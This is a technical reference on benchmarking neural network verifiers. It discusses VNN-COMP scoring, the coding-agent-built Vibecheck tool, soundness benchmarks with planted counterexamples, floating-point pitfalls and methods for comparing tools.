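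The scaling is justified because the number of instances mostly reflects how a proposer chose to divide the available time. Without scaling, safeNLP would supply 32% of the points in the regular track. However, scaling also means that a few answers on a small or difficult benchmark can change a tool's overall standing considerably. If the best tool on a benchmark solved only one instance, that instance would be worth 100 points.

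Counting solved instances instead would leave the first four and the last three places of 2026 unchanged, but it would reorder most of the middle:

| Verifier | Score | Place by score | Instances solved | Place by instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 5 | 1,991 | 6 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 6 | 1,776 | 7 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 7 | 2,048 | 5 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 8 | 1,677 | 8 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 9 | 1,551 | 10 |
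| ACT | 650.3 | 10 | 1,558 | 9 |

Bright, a verifier from the University of Kent, moves up two places. It supports only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks and has results on 11 benchmarks, compared with 19 for NNV. On those 11 benchmarks, Bright scored 1,000.5 points, PyRAT 995.4 and NNV 810.7, which would put Bright third in the whole field. NNV finished ahead of Bright because it earned another 338.9 points on eight benchmarks that Bright did not enter.

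The total therefore rewards tools for handling many benchmarks as well as for doing well on each one. That is reasonable if the aim is to encourage verifiers that work on many kinds of network, but an engineer with a small ReLU classifier would learn more from the results on similar benchmarks. Averaging each tool's scores over only the benchmarks it entered would be a poor substitute, because teams could raise their average by skipping difficult benchmarks.

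A tool's score also depends on the other tools' results. On the ViT benchmark, α,β-CROWN's 123 proofs earned 61.5 points because ACT reported 200. Without ACT, they would have earned 100. The presence of other tools can even change which of two tools ranks higher. If α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck had not entered in 2026 and all other answers had stayed the same, n2v would have finished ahead of Bright, with about 1,064 points to 1,046. Half of n2v's gain would have come from SoundnessBench, where its 14 counterexamples would have been worth 66.7 points instead of 26.4.

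Scores from different years can't be compared directly. α,β-CROWN's total rose from 1,566.9 in 2025 to 2,344.0 in 2026, but the maximum rose from 1,600 to 2,400, so its share of the available points stayed at about 98%.

### Speed and hardware

Kaulen and colleagues report that the 2025 edition, unlike earlier ones, gave no bonus for speed. The 2026 edition kept this rule. On the first ACAS Xu query, nnenum took 0.99 seconds and NNV took 98.3 seconds, and both received 10 points.

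Dropping the bonus removes a reward for differences that may have little to do with verification. When several tools answer in a second or two, their order can depend on how quickly they load their software. But a faster algorithm now improves a tool's score only if it brings an answer within the time limit, so a saturated benchmark no longer separates the leading tools. The competition's stated aim is to compare speed as well as scalability, but readers who care about speed have to consult the published running times.

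The organisers correct the time limits for start-up time. They run each tool on trivial networks and treat its shortest running time as overhead. In 2026 this overhead ranged from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 10.9 seconds for ACT. Without the correction, start-up would have used more than half of ACT's 20 seconds per query on safeNLP, but less than 1% of its average limit on VGG16.

Each team also chooses one of three types of rented Amazon server at similar cost:

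| Server | Processor cores offered | Memory | Graphics card |
|---|---|---|---|
| p3.2xlarge | 8 | 61 GB | V100, 16 GB |
| m5.16xlarge | 64 | 256 GB | none |
| g5.8xlarge | 32 | 128 GB | A10G, 24 GB |

In 2026, 10 of the 13 tools ran on the g5 server and the other three on the m5, which has no graphics card. Those three finished ninth, eleventh and twelfth. These ranks don't isolate the effect of the hardware, because one of the three was SuperSimple, which is basic by design. PyRAT came third on the m5 in 2025 and third again on the g5 in 2026.

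Equal cost is a sensible standard for someone who rents computers, but it covers only hardware. Several tools also need MATLAB or the commercial optimiser Gurobi, and the comparison excludes those licence fees.

### Settings for each benchmark

Teams provide the settings for their own tools. NNV's developers say they vary their sequence of methods by benchmark. The α,β-CROWN team publishes its competition entry separately from its main verifier and tells people to use the entry only to reproduce the competition's results. NeuralSAT's developers, by contrast, say their tool runs on all kinds of benchmarks without tuning.

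Results with tuned settings show how well a tool performs when experts configure it, but they are less informative about how well it will work for an engineer on an unfamiliar network. The ranking doesn't show how much of α,β-CROWN's lead over NeuralSAT comes from tuning.

VNN-COMP asks proposers to generate random instances, but this only partly guards against tuning, because the right way to split a problem or the right batch size depends largely on the network, which teams know in advance. The 2025 and 2026 reports both list less tuning among their ideas for future editions. The organisers could test for tuning by adding a few networks that no team has seen and running every tool on them with its default settings.

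### The 2026 ranking

These were the leading results in the two tracks:

| Verifier | Regular track (maximum 2,400) | Extended track (maximum 600) | Wrong answers in the regular track |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 600.0 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 574.0 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 478.0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | did not enter | 94 |

α,β-CROWN finished 65.4 points ahead of Vibecheck in second place, a much smaller gap than the one between second and third. More than half of that lead, 38.9 points, comes from the traffic-sign benchmark, where α,β-CROWN found 14 more counterexamples than Vibecheck.

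SoundnessBench narrowed α,β-CROWN's overall lead. α,β-CROWN solved 59 of the benchmark's 60 instances but got the other one wrong, so it scored 440 points. Vibecheck solved 53, made no mistakes and scored 530. If α,β-CROWN had answered "unknown" on the instance it got wrong, its overall lead would have been 92.6 points instead of 65.4.

### Vibecheck

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made Vibecheck in about two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", a term for software that an AI system writes from instructions in ordinary language.

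Most components of Wehbe and Bak's tool are standard in the field. It propagates bounds, adjusts the slopes of the lines that enclose each ReLU in the style of α-CROWN, and encloses sets of possible values in geometric shapes called zonotopes and star sets. It can also pass a problem to an exact optimiser. The developers describe only one part, a fast branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors, as "maybe new". Ladner and colleagues reproduce this description, which does not explain how they tested the tool. They also refer readers to a blog post that Bak wrote in July 2026 about its development.

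The same two people also worked on nnenum, which Bak introduced several years earlier. nnenum scored 489.3 points in 2026 and gave 58 wrong answers. It runs without a graphics processor and has results on only about half of the benchmarks, so the comparison doesn't only reflect the difference between human and AI programming. The comparison does show how much a small team could achieve in two months by starting again with a coding agent.

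Public benchmarks suit coding agents, which make the fastest progress when they can run their program, see precisely what failed and try again. VNN-COMP supplies thousands of problems and publishes earlier entrants' answers and running times. The source code of α,β-CROWN and several other verifiers is also public, as are the papers that explain their methods. As a result, turning published ideas into a competitive tool no longer takes a research group years of programming.

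It is harder to tell how well Vibecheck would do on problems that its developers did not have in front of them. The five benchmarks that first appeared in 2026 offer some evidence. The table counts correct answers in both tracks:

| Verifier | Returning benchmarks (3,358 instances) | New benchmarks (260 instances) |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,171 (94.4%) | 238 (91.5%) |
| Vibecheck | 3,120 (92.9%) | 220 (84.6%) |
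| PyRAT | 2,708 (80.6%) | 155 (59.6%) |

Vibecheck nearly matched α,β-CROWN on the old benchmarks but was further behind on the new ones, which is consistent with its developers having fitted it to the old ones. But 12 of the 18 instances that separate the two tools on the new benchmarks come from isomorphic_acasxu, so the difference may reflect Vibecheck's weakness on one kind of relational property. Vibecheck also solved far more of the new instances than PyRAT, an established tool, and was one of only two verifiers to solve any of the 50 Smart Turn instances, so it is implausible that Vibecheck was merely fitted to familiar problems. However, the new benchmarks were not a blind test, because proposers had discussed them publicly before the teams submitted their tools.

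A high score can't establish that a verifier is sound, which matters more when an agent has been improving the program against the score. "Unsat" earns 10 points unless somebody produces a valid counterexample, so a program could gain by reporting "unsat" wherever other tools find no counterexample. There is no sign that Vibecheck does this. On ViT, where that strategy would have earned full marks, it proved 111 properties and left 89 undecided. It answered all 100 instances of SAT ReLU correctly, and the proposer of that benchmark knows the right answers from how he constructed it. On SoundnessBench, where counterexamples are hidden from ordinary searches, it found 39 of them and gave no false results. These are good results for a new tool, but they cover only particular networks, and its handling of some other layer or input range could still contain a bug.

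The result is also weak evidence of what a coding agent could do for someone without verification experience. Bak has developed verifiers for years, has helped organise the competition since its early editions, and was one of its two general chairs in 2026. He and Wehbe knew which techniques were worth combining and what a suspicious answer looks like. The published description doesn't include how many hours they spent directing the agent or how much of the code they read.

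## Checking that the answers are right

The competition counts an "unsat" answer as correct unless some tool produces a valid counterexample. Wrong "unsat" answers are therefore most likely to go unnoticed on the hardest instances, where counterexamples are hardest to find.

In 2023, Marabou reported that it had proved every property in the ViT benchmark, and no other tool could refute any of them. *SoundnessBench* notes that these proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver.

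Agreement between tools doesn't prove that an answer is right, because several of them share code. NeuralSAT and SuperSimple both compute bounds with auto_LiRPA, a library from the developers of α,β-CROWN. A mistake in that library can lead all three verifiers to the same wrong answer.

Some researchers build instances whose answers they know in advance. They can use false properties to detect when a tool wrongly reports a proof. They can also use true properties to detect invalid counterexamples and to measure how many of them a tool fails to prove.

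### Hiding counterexamples from PGD

The team behind *SoundnessBench*, which includes developers of α,β-CROWN, trains small networks with deliberate faults:

1. Generate 20 random points with 10, 25 or 75 coordinates each, give each point a random label, and put a box of radius 0.2 or 0.5 around it. The boxes must not overlap.
2. For ten of the points, choose a counterexample near a corner of the box, with every coordinate at least 98% of the way to the edge.
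3. Train the network to give a wrong label at the chosen counterexamples and the right label wherever PGD looks.
4. Attack the trained network with 1,000 PGD restarts of 5,000 steps each and with AutoAttack, a combination of several attacks. Discard any instance where an attack succeeds.

The two training aims conflict, because correcting the network's errors near a planted counterexample tends to remove the counterexample too. The team therefore requires the wrong label to lead by only 0.01, since a larger lead made the counterexample easier to find. They also train on the attack points from the last 300 rounds, because a network trained only on the latest ones became vulnerable to earlier ones again. The remaining faults are tiny. On two networks the team measured, moving a counterexample by an average of 0.00026 on one and 0.00073 on the other restored the right label.

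Of 260 planted counterexamples in 26 networks, 206 survived the attacks. The team then gave each verifier 100 seconds per instance. These counts follow from the percentages they report:

| Verifier | False proofs | Instances it could read | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting activations | 10 | 206 | average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 | 206 | average pooling |
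| NeuralSAT, splitting activations | 10 | 206 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 | 206 | average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | 206 | tanh, transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | 186 | none |
| PyRAT | 0 | 186 | none |

The errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from the same bug in the auto_LiRPA library, which affected average pooling. Average pooling shrinks an image by sliding a window across it and taking the mean at each stop. The library computed bounds as if the window always moved by its own width, so for other step sizes the bounds were for a different network, and it gave no warning. Its developers fixed the bug using the team's test cases. Nobody has established the cause of Marabou's errors, though its developers suspect its interaction with the optimiser Gurobi. Marabou's 2023 version wrongly reported 19 of the 20 false transformer properties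 as proved, so its perfect ViT score that year is very weak evidence that its answers were right.

No verifier gave a false proof on the fully connected networks or on the convolutional ReLU networks without pooling. This is reassuring for those layer types but does not rule out bugs in others. Because each network also has ten ordinary instances, developers can't assume that "unsat" is always wrong. The 2025 competition version omitted these instances, and all 50 of its properties were false.

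### Logic formulas with known answers

Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU benchmark uses random logic formulas, 50 with a solution and 50 without. According to Kaulen and colleagues, a formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs between 0 and 1, one hidden layer of c + 2v ReLUs, and two outputs. The formula has a solution exactly when some input gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0.

Here is a formula with two variables and no solution:

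(x₁ or x₂) and (x₁ or not x₂) and (not x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or not x₂)

One choice of weights that fits Manino's layer sizes gives each clause a ReLU that equals 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true:

- c₁ = ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)
- c₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- c₃ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- c₄ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The first output is y₁ = 1 − c₁ − c₂ − c₃ − c₄, which reaches 1 only if all four units are zero. The second, y₂, is the sum of ReLU(xᵢ) − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1) over both variables. Each term is the distance from xᵢ to the nearer of 0 and 1, so y₂ is zero only if each input is exactly 0 or 1.

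| x₁ | x₂ | Units equal to 1 | y₁ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | c₁ | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | c₂ | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | c₃ | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | c₄ | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | none | 1 | 1 |

No row meets both conditions, so the right answer is "unsat". The second output is necessary because, as the last row shows, the halfway point makes every clause unit zero even though the formula has no solution. If we delete the fourth clause, the input (1, 1) gives y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 0, and the right answer becomes "sat".

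The real formulas have up to 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, CORA and NeuralSAT answered all 100 instances correctly. PyRAT found all 50 counterexamples but proved only nine of the true properties. SobolBox found ten counterexamples, proved none of the true properties, and received 33 penalties for answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. In 2026 its developer added a separate search, which never answers "unsat", for benchmarks with binary inputs and outputs.

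### Properties that are true by construction

Troxell and colleagues mostly build true properties. One of their nine constructions uses pairs of ReLUs that receive the same number s plus different constants. Suppose the correct label's score is

1 + ReLU(s + 1) − ReLU(s)

and every other score is 0. The first ReLU is never smaller than the second, so the correct label's score is always at least 1 and the property holds whatever s is. If s ranges from −2 to 2, a verifier that bounds the two ReLUs separately gets [0, 3] and [0, 2], and can only prove that the score is at least −1. Any number of earlier layers can compute s, so the network can grow without changing the answer.

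Another construction uses an optimiser to compute the distance r from a test point to its nearest counterexample. The property is true at a radius of 0.999r, but several verifiers returned "sat". Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the false "sat" results they saw to numerical tolerances. The ground truth is slightly less certain here than for the paired ReLUs, because optimisers usually also work with rounded numbers.

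They also tried radii slightly above r, which make the property false, and one popular verifier wrongly returned "unsat". Its code mishandled output conditions joined by OR, a bug its developers have since fixed. Every image-robustness query with more than two labels has such a condition, so the bug could have affected a large share of published results. Testing only true properties would not have exposed it, because "unsat" is the correct result for all of them.

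Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on 225 true instances, allowing 600 seconds for each. α,β-CROWN proved 193, NeuralSAT 188, PyRAT 160, Marabou 122 and nnenum 105. Many failures came from operations that a tool did not support.

### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Even a verifier without bugs may reason about a slightly different network from the one that people run, because computers round. A 32-bit number holds about seven significant digits, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 leaves it unchanged. A computer that works out

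1 + 100,000,000 − 100,000,000

from left to right gets 0, and one that does the subtraction first gets 1. Different processors and software libraries add up the terms of a layer in different orders, so the same network can give different outputs on two machines.

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori and colleagues (2021) exploited such errors to build networks that a complete verifier wrongly reported as robust. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2021) instead started with an ordinary trained network, then searched for and found inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness claims.

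The usual remedy is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the computed range always contains the exact result. Szász and colleagues (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that this is not enough, because a deployed network outputs a rounded result, which may fall outside that range. In the example above, a verifier that subtracts first gets a range containing only 1, which is correct for real numbers, but the deployed network may return 0. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behavior in response, and these networks misled every verifier they tested. Covering every order in which a machine might add the terms would take much more computation.

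These attacks matter mostly when someone has a reason to deceive the verifier. In an ordinary network, rounding errors are tiny and affect the result only when an output is very close to the threshold.

### The tolerance dispute of 2025

While preparing the report on the 2025 competition, the organisers discovered that some counterexamples had outputs so close to the threshold that they broke the property on one machine but not on another. Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told the participants that the organisers would publish two sets of results. In one, a counterexample had to break the property with no tolerance when the organisers reran it. In the other, it could miss by up to 10⁻⁶.

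The tools' answers were the same in both sets, but the number of recorded errors was very different:

| Verifier | Errors, no tolerance | Errors, tolerance of 10⁻⁶ | Source of the extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | safeNLP |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | SoundnessBench |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | cifar100 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | SoundnessBench |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | MetaRoom |

With a looser test for counterexamples, more proofs are marked wrong, because an "unsat" answer counts as wrong once anyone has a valid counterexample. For example, the toy network from the start of this reference has a lowest output of −4, so the property y > −4.0000005 is true. Suppose one tool proves it and another submits the input (2, 2), where y is −4. This input misses a violation by only 0.0000005, so the tolerant test accepts it and the correct proof is marked wrong. The exact test rejects this input, but it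 can also reject a genuine counterexample if rounding on the organisers' machine lifts the output just above the threshold. In that case, a false proof may not be marked wrong.

The benchmarks with known answers help show which mistake was more common. All 50 SoundnessBench properties were false, yet the exact test accepted 12 "proofs" from NeuralSAT and 18 from CORA. CORA scored 36 of the 100 points on this benchmark without giving any correct answers. The tolerant test caught all 30 false proofs. On safeNLP, SobolBox answered "unsat" at least 795 times, while α,β-CROWN proved only 433 properties and reported counterexamples to the other 647, so most of SobolBox's extra errors were probably real.

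On MetaRoom, two of PyRAT's proofs conflicted with counterexamples that only the tolerant test accepted, and nobody knows the true answers. PyRAT may have been right both times, but its score on the benchmark fell from 100 to 68.7.

The exact test also led to contradictory scores. On safeNLP, 795 proofs from SobolBox and 647 counterexamples from α,β-CROWN were counted as correct, although there were only 1,080 properties, so at least 362 properties were counted as both true and false. Evidently, a counterexample that failed the exact test still earned points for the tool that found it, but could not be used to refute another tool's proof.

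The choice of test changed the ranking only by swapping NNV and nnenum. NNV came fifth without the tolerance and sixth with it. The swap was entirely due to the cifar100 benchmark, where the exact test accepted all 190 of NNV's proofs and gave it full marks. The tolerant test rejected 19 of them, which reduced NNV's score there to zero and its total from 796.4 to 697.3. For larger networks, NNV can use a statistical method that offers only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the rejected proofs.

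### The 2026 rule

In 2026 the organisers began to treat inputs and outputs differently. Ladner and colleagues explain that relaxing the input conditions changes the problem, because a larger set of inputs may contain a counterexample that the original set does not. A submitted input must therefore satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers then run it on a CPU with fixed versions of the software, including ONNX Runtime 1.26.0, and classify the output:

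| Output in the reference run | Effect on the tool that answered "sat" | Effect on tools that answered "unsat" |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks the property exactly | full points | penalty |
| Misses by at most 10⁻⁴ | full points | none |
| Misses by more | penalty | none |

Rounding can make a tool's answer fail the exact input condition. The decimal 0.1 has no exact binary form, and the nearest 32-bit floating-point number is about 0.1000000015. If the box has an upper bound of 0.1 and the check uses higher precision, this number lies just outside the box. PGD often ends on the edge of the box, so a tool should round its final input inwards before submitting it.

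Keeping the software fixed makes the verdicts reproducible, but the reference run still rounds numbers, so rounding may decide whether a counterexample very close to the threshold passes. Each team's counterexamples also run on the processor of the server that team chose, so two teams could, in principle, submit the same input and get different verdicts.

The rule also still awards points for contradictory answers. On the toy property above, the proof and the input (2, 2) would each earn full points. The output tolerance is now 100 times wider than in 2025, so a tool can earn points on a true property by finding an input whose output is within 10⁻⁴ of a violation. This probably explains why no tool lost points for the contradictory answers on the adaptive cruise control benchmark. A false proof also goes unpenalized if the only counterexamples found are near misses.

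These compromises are reasonable when nobody knows the true answer, but they are unnecessary on SAT ReLU and SoundnessBench. The organisers could score "unsat" answers there against the known results, and they say in both the 2025 and 2026 reports that they will explore this. On other benchmarks, tools that find a near miss could keep searching for a counterexample that breaks the property by a clear margin and so holds on any machine.

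### Proofs that a program can check

A verifier could also submit evidence for its "unsat" answers. For a ReLU network this evidence can be quite simple. Take the toy network again, with the property y > −5 and the case where unit a is active. Unit b is then inactive and y = −x₁ − x₂, so a counterexample would have to satisfy

- −x₁ − x₂ ≤ −5
- x₁ ≤ 2
- x₂ ≤ 2

Adding the three inequalities gives 0 ≤ −1, which is impossible. In the other case, y = x₁ + x₂. Adding x₁ + x₂ ≤ −5, −x₁ ≤ 2 and −x₂ ≤ 2 gives the same contradiction.

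The proof consists of the split into cases, the reason b's state follows from a's, and a multiplier for each inequality (here always 1). Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. A short program can check the multipliers with exact fractions, without relying on the verifier's code or its rounding.

Isac and colleagues added such proofs to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) and reported little extra running time on ACAS Xu networks. Larger problems need much larger proofs, because every final case needs its own multipliers. For one MNIST network, Ren and colleagues recorded a search tree of 2,535 subproblems, about half of which would be final cases. If each final case used one multiplier per pixel, the proof for a single image would contain about a million numbers, not counting any for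 the ReLUs.

Requiring proofs also limits the choice of verifier. *SoundnessBench* points out that existing proof-producing methods are tied to a particular verifier and can't check the answers of most others. Someone who switches to Marabou to get proofs will probably solve fewer problems, since it proved 122 of 225 instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 193 of the same set. To produce proofs, the fastest verifiers would have to convert the rounded bounds they propagate on graphics cards into inequalities that hold exactly. Even then, a proof about real numbers would not cover the rounding in a deployed network.

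Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs of "unsat" as a long-term goal for the competition. The organisers could begin with optional proofs for ACAS Xu, where the networks are small and Isac and colleagues have shown that proof production works.

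## Comparing verifiers in a paper

Most new verifiers first appear in a paper, where their developers choose the networks, the rival tools and the settings. In *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) complain that authors typically use only a few benchmarks, often ones they created to test their own method, and rarely explain how they chose the rival tools. As a result, the developers of several tools have each claimed to have the state of the art, although nobody had compared the tools directly.

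The competition had more variety, but König and colleagues counted only 17 networks in the six 2022 benchmarks on the local robustness of image classifiers. They collected 79 networks from public repositories, 41 for MNIST and 38 for CIFAR-10, and checked local robustness at 100 images per network. The main radius was 0.012, about 3/255, and they later used nine radii from 0.004 to 0.04. They ran eight complete verifiers with default settings, as a newcomer would, and allowed an hour per query. Tools that did not use a graphics card got one processor core and 3 GB of memory. The experiments took about 16 years of processor time and one year of graphics-card time.

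These are the numbers of instances solved at the main radius on ReLU networks without max pooling:

| Verifier | Graphics card | MNIST, of 2,500 | CIFAR-10, of 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | no | 1,799 | 841 |
| nnenum | no | 1,754 | 76 |
| Marabou | no | 1,001 | 400 |
| Neurify | no | 871 | 915 |
| BaBSB | no | 358 | 307 |
| β-CROWN | yes | 2,247 | 1,828 |
| MN-BaB | yes | 2,103 | 1,639 |
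| BaDNB | yes | 1,188 | 2,332 |

König and colleagues submitted the study in January 2023, and its ranking is now out of date. Of the eight tools, only nnenum and β-CROWN, as part of α,β-CROWN, entered the 2026 competition. The study is still useful for its method and for what it shows about counts like these.

### What the counts measure

König and colleagues conclude that no verifier dominates and that the best ones strongly complement each other. The table supports the first claim, since different verifiers led on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in both hardware groups. The second claim needs some qualification because, in each group and on each dataset, the best tool alone solved between 94% and 99% of the instances that the whole group solved together. On MNIST, VeriNet and nnenum solved 1,817 instances when run side by side for half an hour each, only 18 more than VeriNet solved in a full hour.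 On CIFAR-10, Neurify and VeriNet together solved 963, 5% more than Neurify alone.

Many of the differences between tools have little to do with their verification algorithms. BaDNB never timed out on the MNIST networks, and all 1,312 of its failures were errors, such as an unsupported network structure. Neurify had 1,000 errors on MNIST, mostly because it expects image arrays with two or four dimensions and many of the networks use three. On CIFAR-10, nnenum ran out of memory 1,024 times. More memory might not have helped much, because on MNIST a tenfold increase mainly turned its memory failures into timeouts.

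Such errors can distort average times even more. König and colleagues report an average of 1,760 seconds for BaDNB on MNIST and 96 seconds for β-CROWN. The averages cover all 2,308 instances that at least one of the three graphics-card tools solved, and count each failure as 3,600 seconds. BaDNB failed on 1,120 of these instances, and those failures account for 1,747 of its 1,760 seconds. It averaged about 25 seconds on the instances it could process.

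### A tool's contribution to a portfolio

A verifier that solves few instances may still be worth having if it solves ones that others can't. König and colleagues measure this by imagining a portfolio, a set of verifiers that all run on the same instance until one of them answers. If s(V) is the number of instances that at least one verifier in the set V solves, the marginal contribution of verifier v is

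MC(v) = s(V) − s(V without v),

the number of instances that only v solves. This can be misleading when tools overlap. β-CROWN solved the most MNIST instances of the three graphics-card tools, but its marginal contribution was zero because the other two covered everything it solved.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, avoids this problem. It adds the verifiers to the portfolio one at a time, records how many new instances v brings, and averages that number over all n! possible orders:

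φ(v) = (1/n!) · Σ [s(verifiers before v, plus v) − s(verifiers before v)].

Shapley values are easier to compute when the score is the number of solved instances. If k verifiers solve an instance, the first of them in the order gets the credit. Each is equally likely to come first, so each gets 1/k of a point, and the Shapley values add up to the number of instances that the portfolio solves. On the MNIST networks with sigmoid activations, for example, β-CROWN and MN-BaB solved 304 instances in common, β-CROWN alone solved two more, and MN-BaB alone solved one more. Their Shapley values are 304/2 + 2 = 154 and 304/2 + 1 = 153.

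König and colleagues mostly report both measures as shares of the total, which can make tiny differences look large. In the sigmoid example, β-CROWN's relative marginal contribution is 0.66, but this represents two instances out of 307. BaDNB's 0.90 on the CIFAR-10 ReLU networks represents 250 instances. Both measures also depend on which other tools are compared. For example, adding a near-copy of a verifier reduces the original's marginal contribution to almost nothing.

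Marginal contribution also gives full credit for answers that no other tool has confirmed. König and colleagues reanalysed the 2022 competition and found that, on convolutional and residual networks, Marabou solved 122 instances, including 36 that no other tool solved, while β-CROWN solved 312, including 15 that no other tool solved. Marabou may have a distinctive strength, but false proofs would produce the same figure, so an author should check such answers individually.

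Among the GPU-based tools in that competition, β-CROWN solved nearly everything the other two did. König and colleagues attribute the difference from their own results mostly to their larger and more varied set of networks. The competition's entrants had also tuned their tools to its benchmarks, which may be another reason.

### Ten instances and two winners

Suppose verifiers A and B each try ten instances with a 100-second limit. The table gives their times in seconds, with a dash for a timeout.

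| Instance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | – | – | – |
| B | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 | – | 55 | 80 | – |

The usual measures disagree about which is better:

| Measure | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instances solved | 7 | 8 | B |
| Mean time on solved instances | 3.0 s | 37.5 s | A |
| Mean time, timeout counted as 100 s | 32.1 s | 50.0 s | A |
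| Mean time, timeout counted as 200 s | 62.1 s | 70.0 s | A |
| Mean time, timeout counted as 1,000 s | 302.1 s | 230.0 s | B |

The mean time on solved instances is the least reliable of these measures. If B had failed to solve instances 8 and 9, its mean would have improved from 37.5 to 27.5 seconds. A penalised mean avoids rewarding such failures by adding a penalty for each timeout, but someone has to choose the penalty. Here A ranks first if a timeout counts as less than about 2.8 times the time limit, and B ranks first if it counts as more.

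Together, A and B solve nine instances. A has a marginal contribution of 1 and a Shapley value of 4, and B has a marginal contribution of 2 and a Shapley value of 5. How a portfolio divides the 100 seconds between them determines whether it solves more instances than either alone. With 50 seconds each, A still solves seven instances, but B solves only the first six, which A also solves, so the portfolio solves seven. With 10 seconds for A and 90 for B, the portfolio solves all nine.

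### Reading a cactus plot

A cactus plot shows results for every time limit at once. Each verifier's curve plots its solving times, sorted from shortest to longest, against the number of instances solved. B's points are (1, 15), (2, 20) and so on up to (8, 80). A's curve stays close to the bottom and stops at seven instances, while B's starts higher and continues to eight.

When the horizontal axis shows the number solved, a tool that solved more has a curve that extends further right, and a lower curve means less time. Some authors, such as König and colleagues, swap the axes so that a higher curve is better. Others plot cumulative time, which makes every curve steeper. The axis labels should make clear which version is plotted.

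To find the result at a shorter limit, draw a line across the plot at that time and count the points below it:

| Limit | 10 s | 50 s | 60 s | 80 s | 100 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved by A | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Solved by B | 0 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 |

Verifier A leads at any time limit below 55 seconds, and verifier B leads at any limit of 80 seconds or more. When curves cross like this, an author can decide the winner by choosing the time limit. If one curve is better throughout, the ranking does not depend on that choice.

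A cactus plot orders the instances separately for each tool, so it can't show which instances a tool solved. The seventh point is instance 7 for tool A and instance 8 for tool B. To compare two tools on each instance, König and colleagues use a scatter plot, where each dot is an instance and the axes give the two tools' times. Dots far from the diagonal are instances on which one tool was much faster.

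### Choices to disclose

A misclassified image is its own counterexample at every radius, so a verifier can "solve" the instance by running the network once. One of König and colleagues' results may be an example. On a CIFAR-10 network with max pooling, MN-BaB solved 64 of 100 instances, all by finding counterexamples, in an average of 0.008 seconds. Across the nine radii it solved 576, exactly nine times 64. Attacks on correctly classified images should succeed more often at a radius of 0.04 than at 0.004, so the 64 images were probably misclassified from the start. No other tool solved any instance in that category, so MN-BaB received all the credit for it.

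*Proofs and counterexamples.* On CIFAR-10, most of the answers that König and colleagues counted were counterexamples. When they compared all eight tools at similar cost, the results for the ReLU networks were:

| Verifier | Solved | Of these, proved robust |
|---|---|---|
| BaDNB | 2,217 | 86 |
| β-CROWN | 1,819 | 61 |
| MN-BaB | 1,622 | 16 |
| Neurify | 915 | 20 |

MN-BaB solved nearly 90% as many instances as β-CROWN but proved only about a quarter as many robust. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports a similar problem with α,β-CROWN on four image benchmarks. PGD had found every counterexample before branch and bound began, so only the true properties could show whether the proposed change to branch and bound helped. The way a study labels answers can also affect the split between "sat" and "unsat". König (2025) explains in *Automated machine learning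 for neural network verification* that some verifiers gave no counterexamples by default and that the study treated the affected instances as "unsat".

The best verifier can depend on the radius as well as the time limit. On MNIST, Marabou did much worse than most of the other CPU-only tools at small radii but matched or beat them at large ones. Over all nine radii, it solved 784 ReLU instances that none of the other four solved, compared with 20 at the main radius alone.

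Equal cost is hard to define for verifiers that run on different hardware. König and colleagues compared a small rented machine, at $0.0464 an hour, with a machine with a graphics card, at $2.176 an hour, and cut the time limit for graphics-card tools by a factor of 46.9, to about 77 seconds. The study's earlier workshop version, *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in CPU-based Local Robustness Verification*, gives a price ratio of only about 1.4 for machines that both have 32 cores. The larger ratio makes sense for someone who runs many queries in parallel on cheap machines, and the smaller one for someone who gives each query a whole machine. β-CROWN still solved 2,245 of the MNIST instances after the larger cut, so the choice of ratio hardly mattered in that case.

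Ladner and colleagues list α,β-CROWN as supporting both 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. The 64-bit format has about 16 significant digits instead of seven, but takes twice the memory and is much slower on many graphics cards. A verifier may therefore be faster than another partly because it uses 32-bit numbers, which have larger rounding errors.

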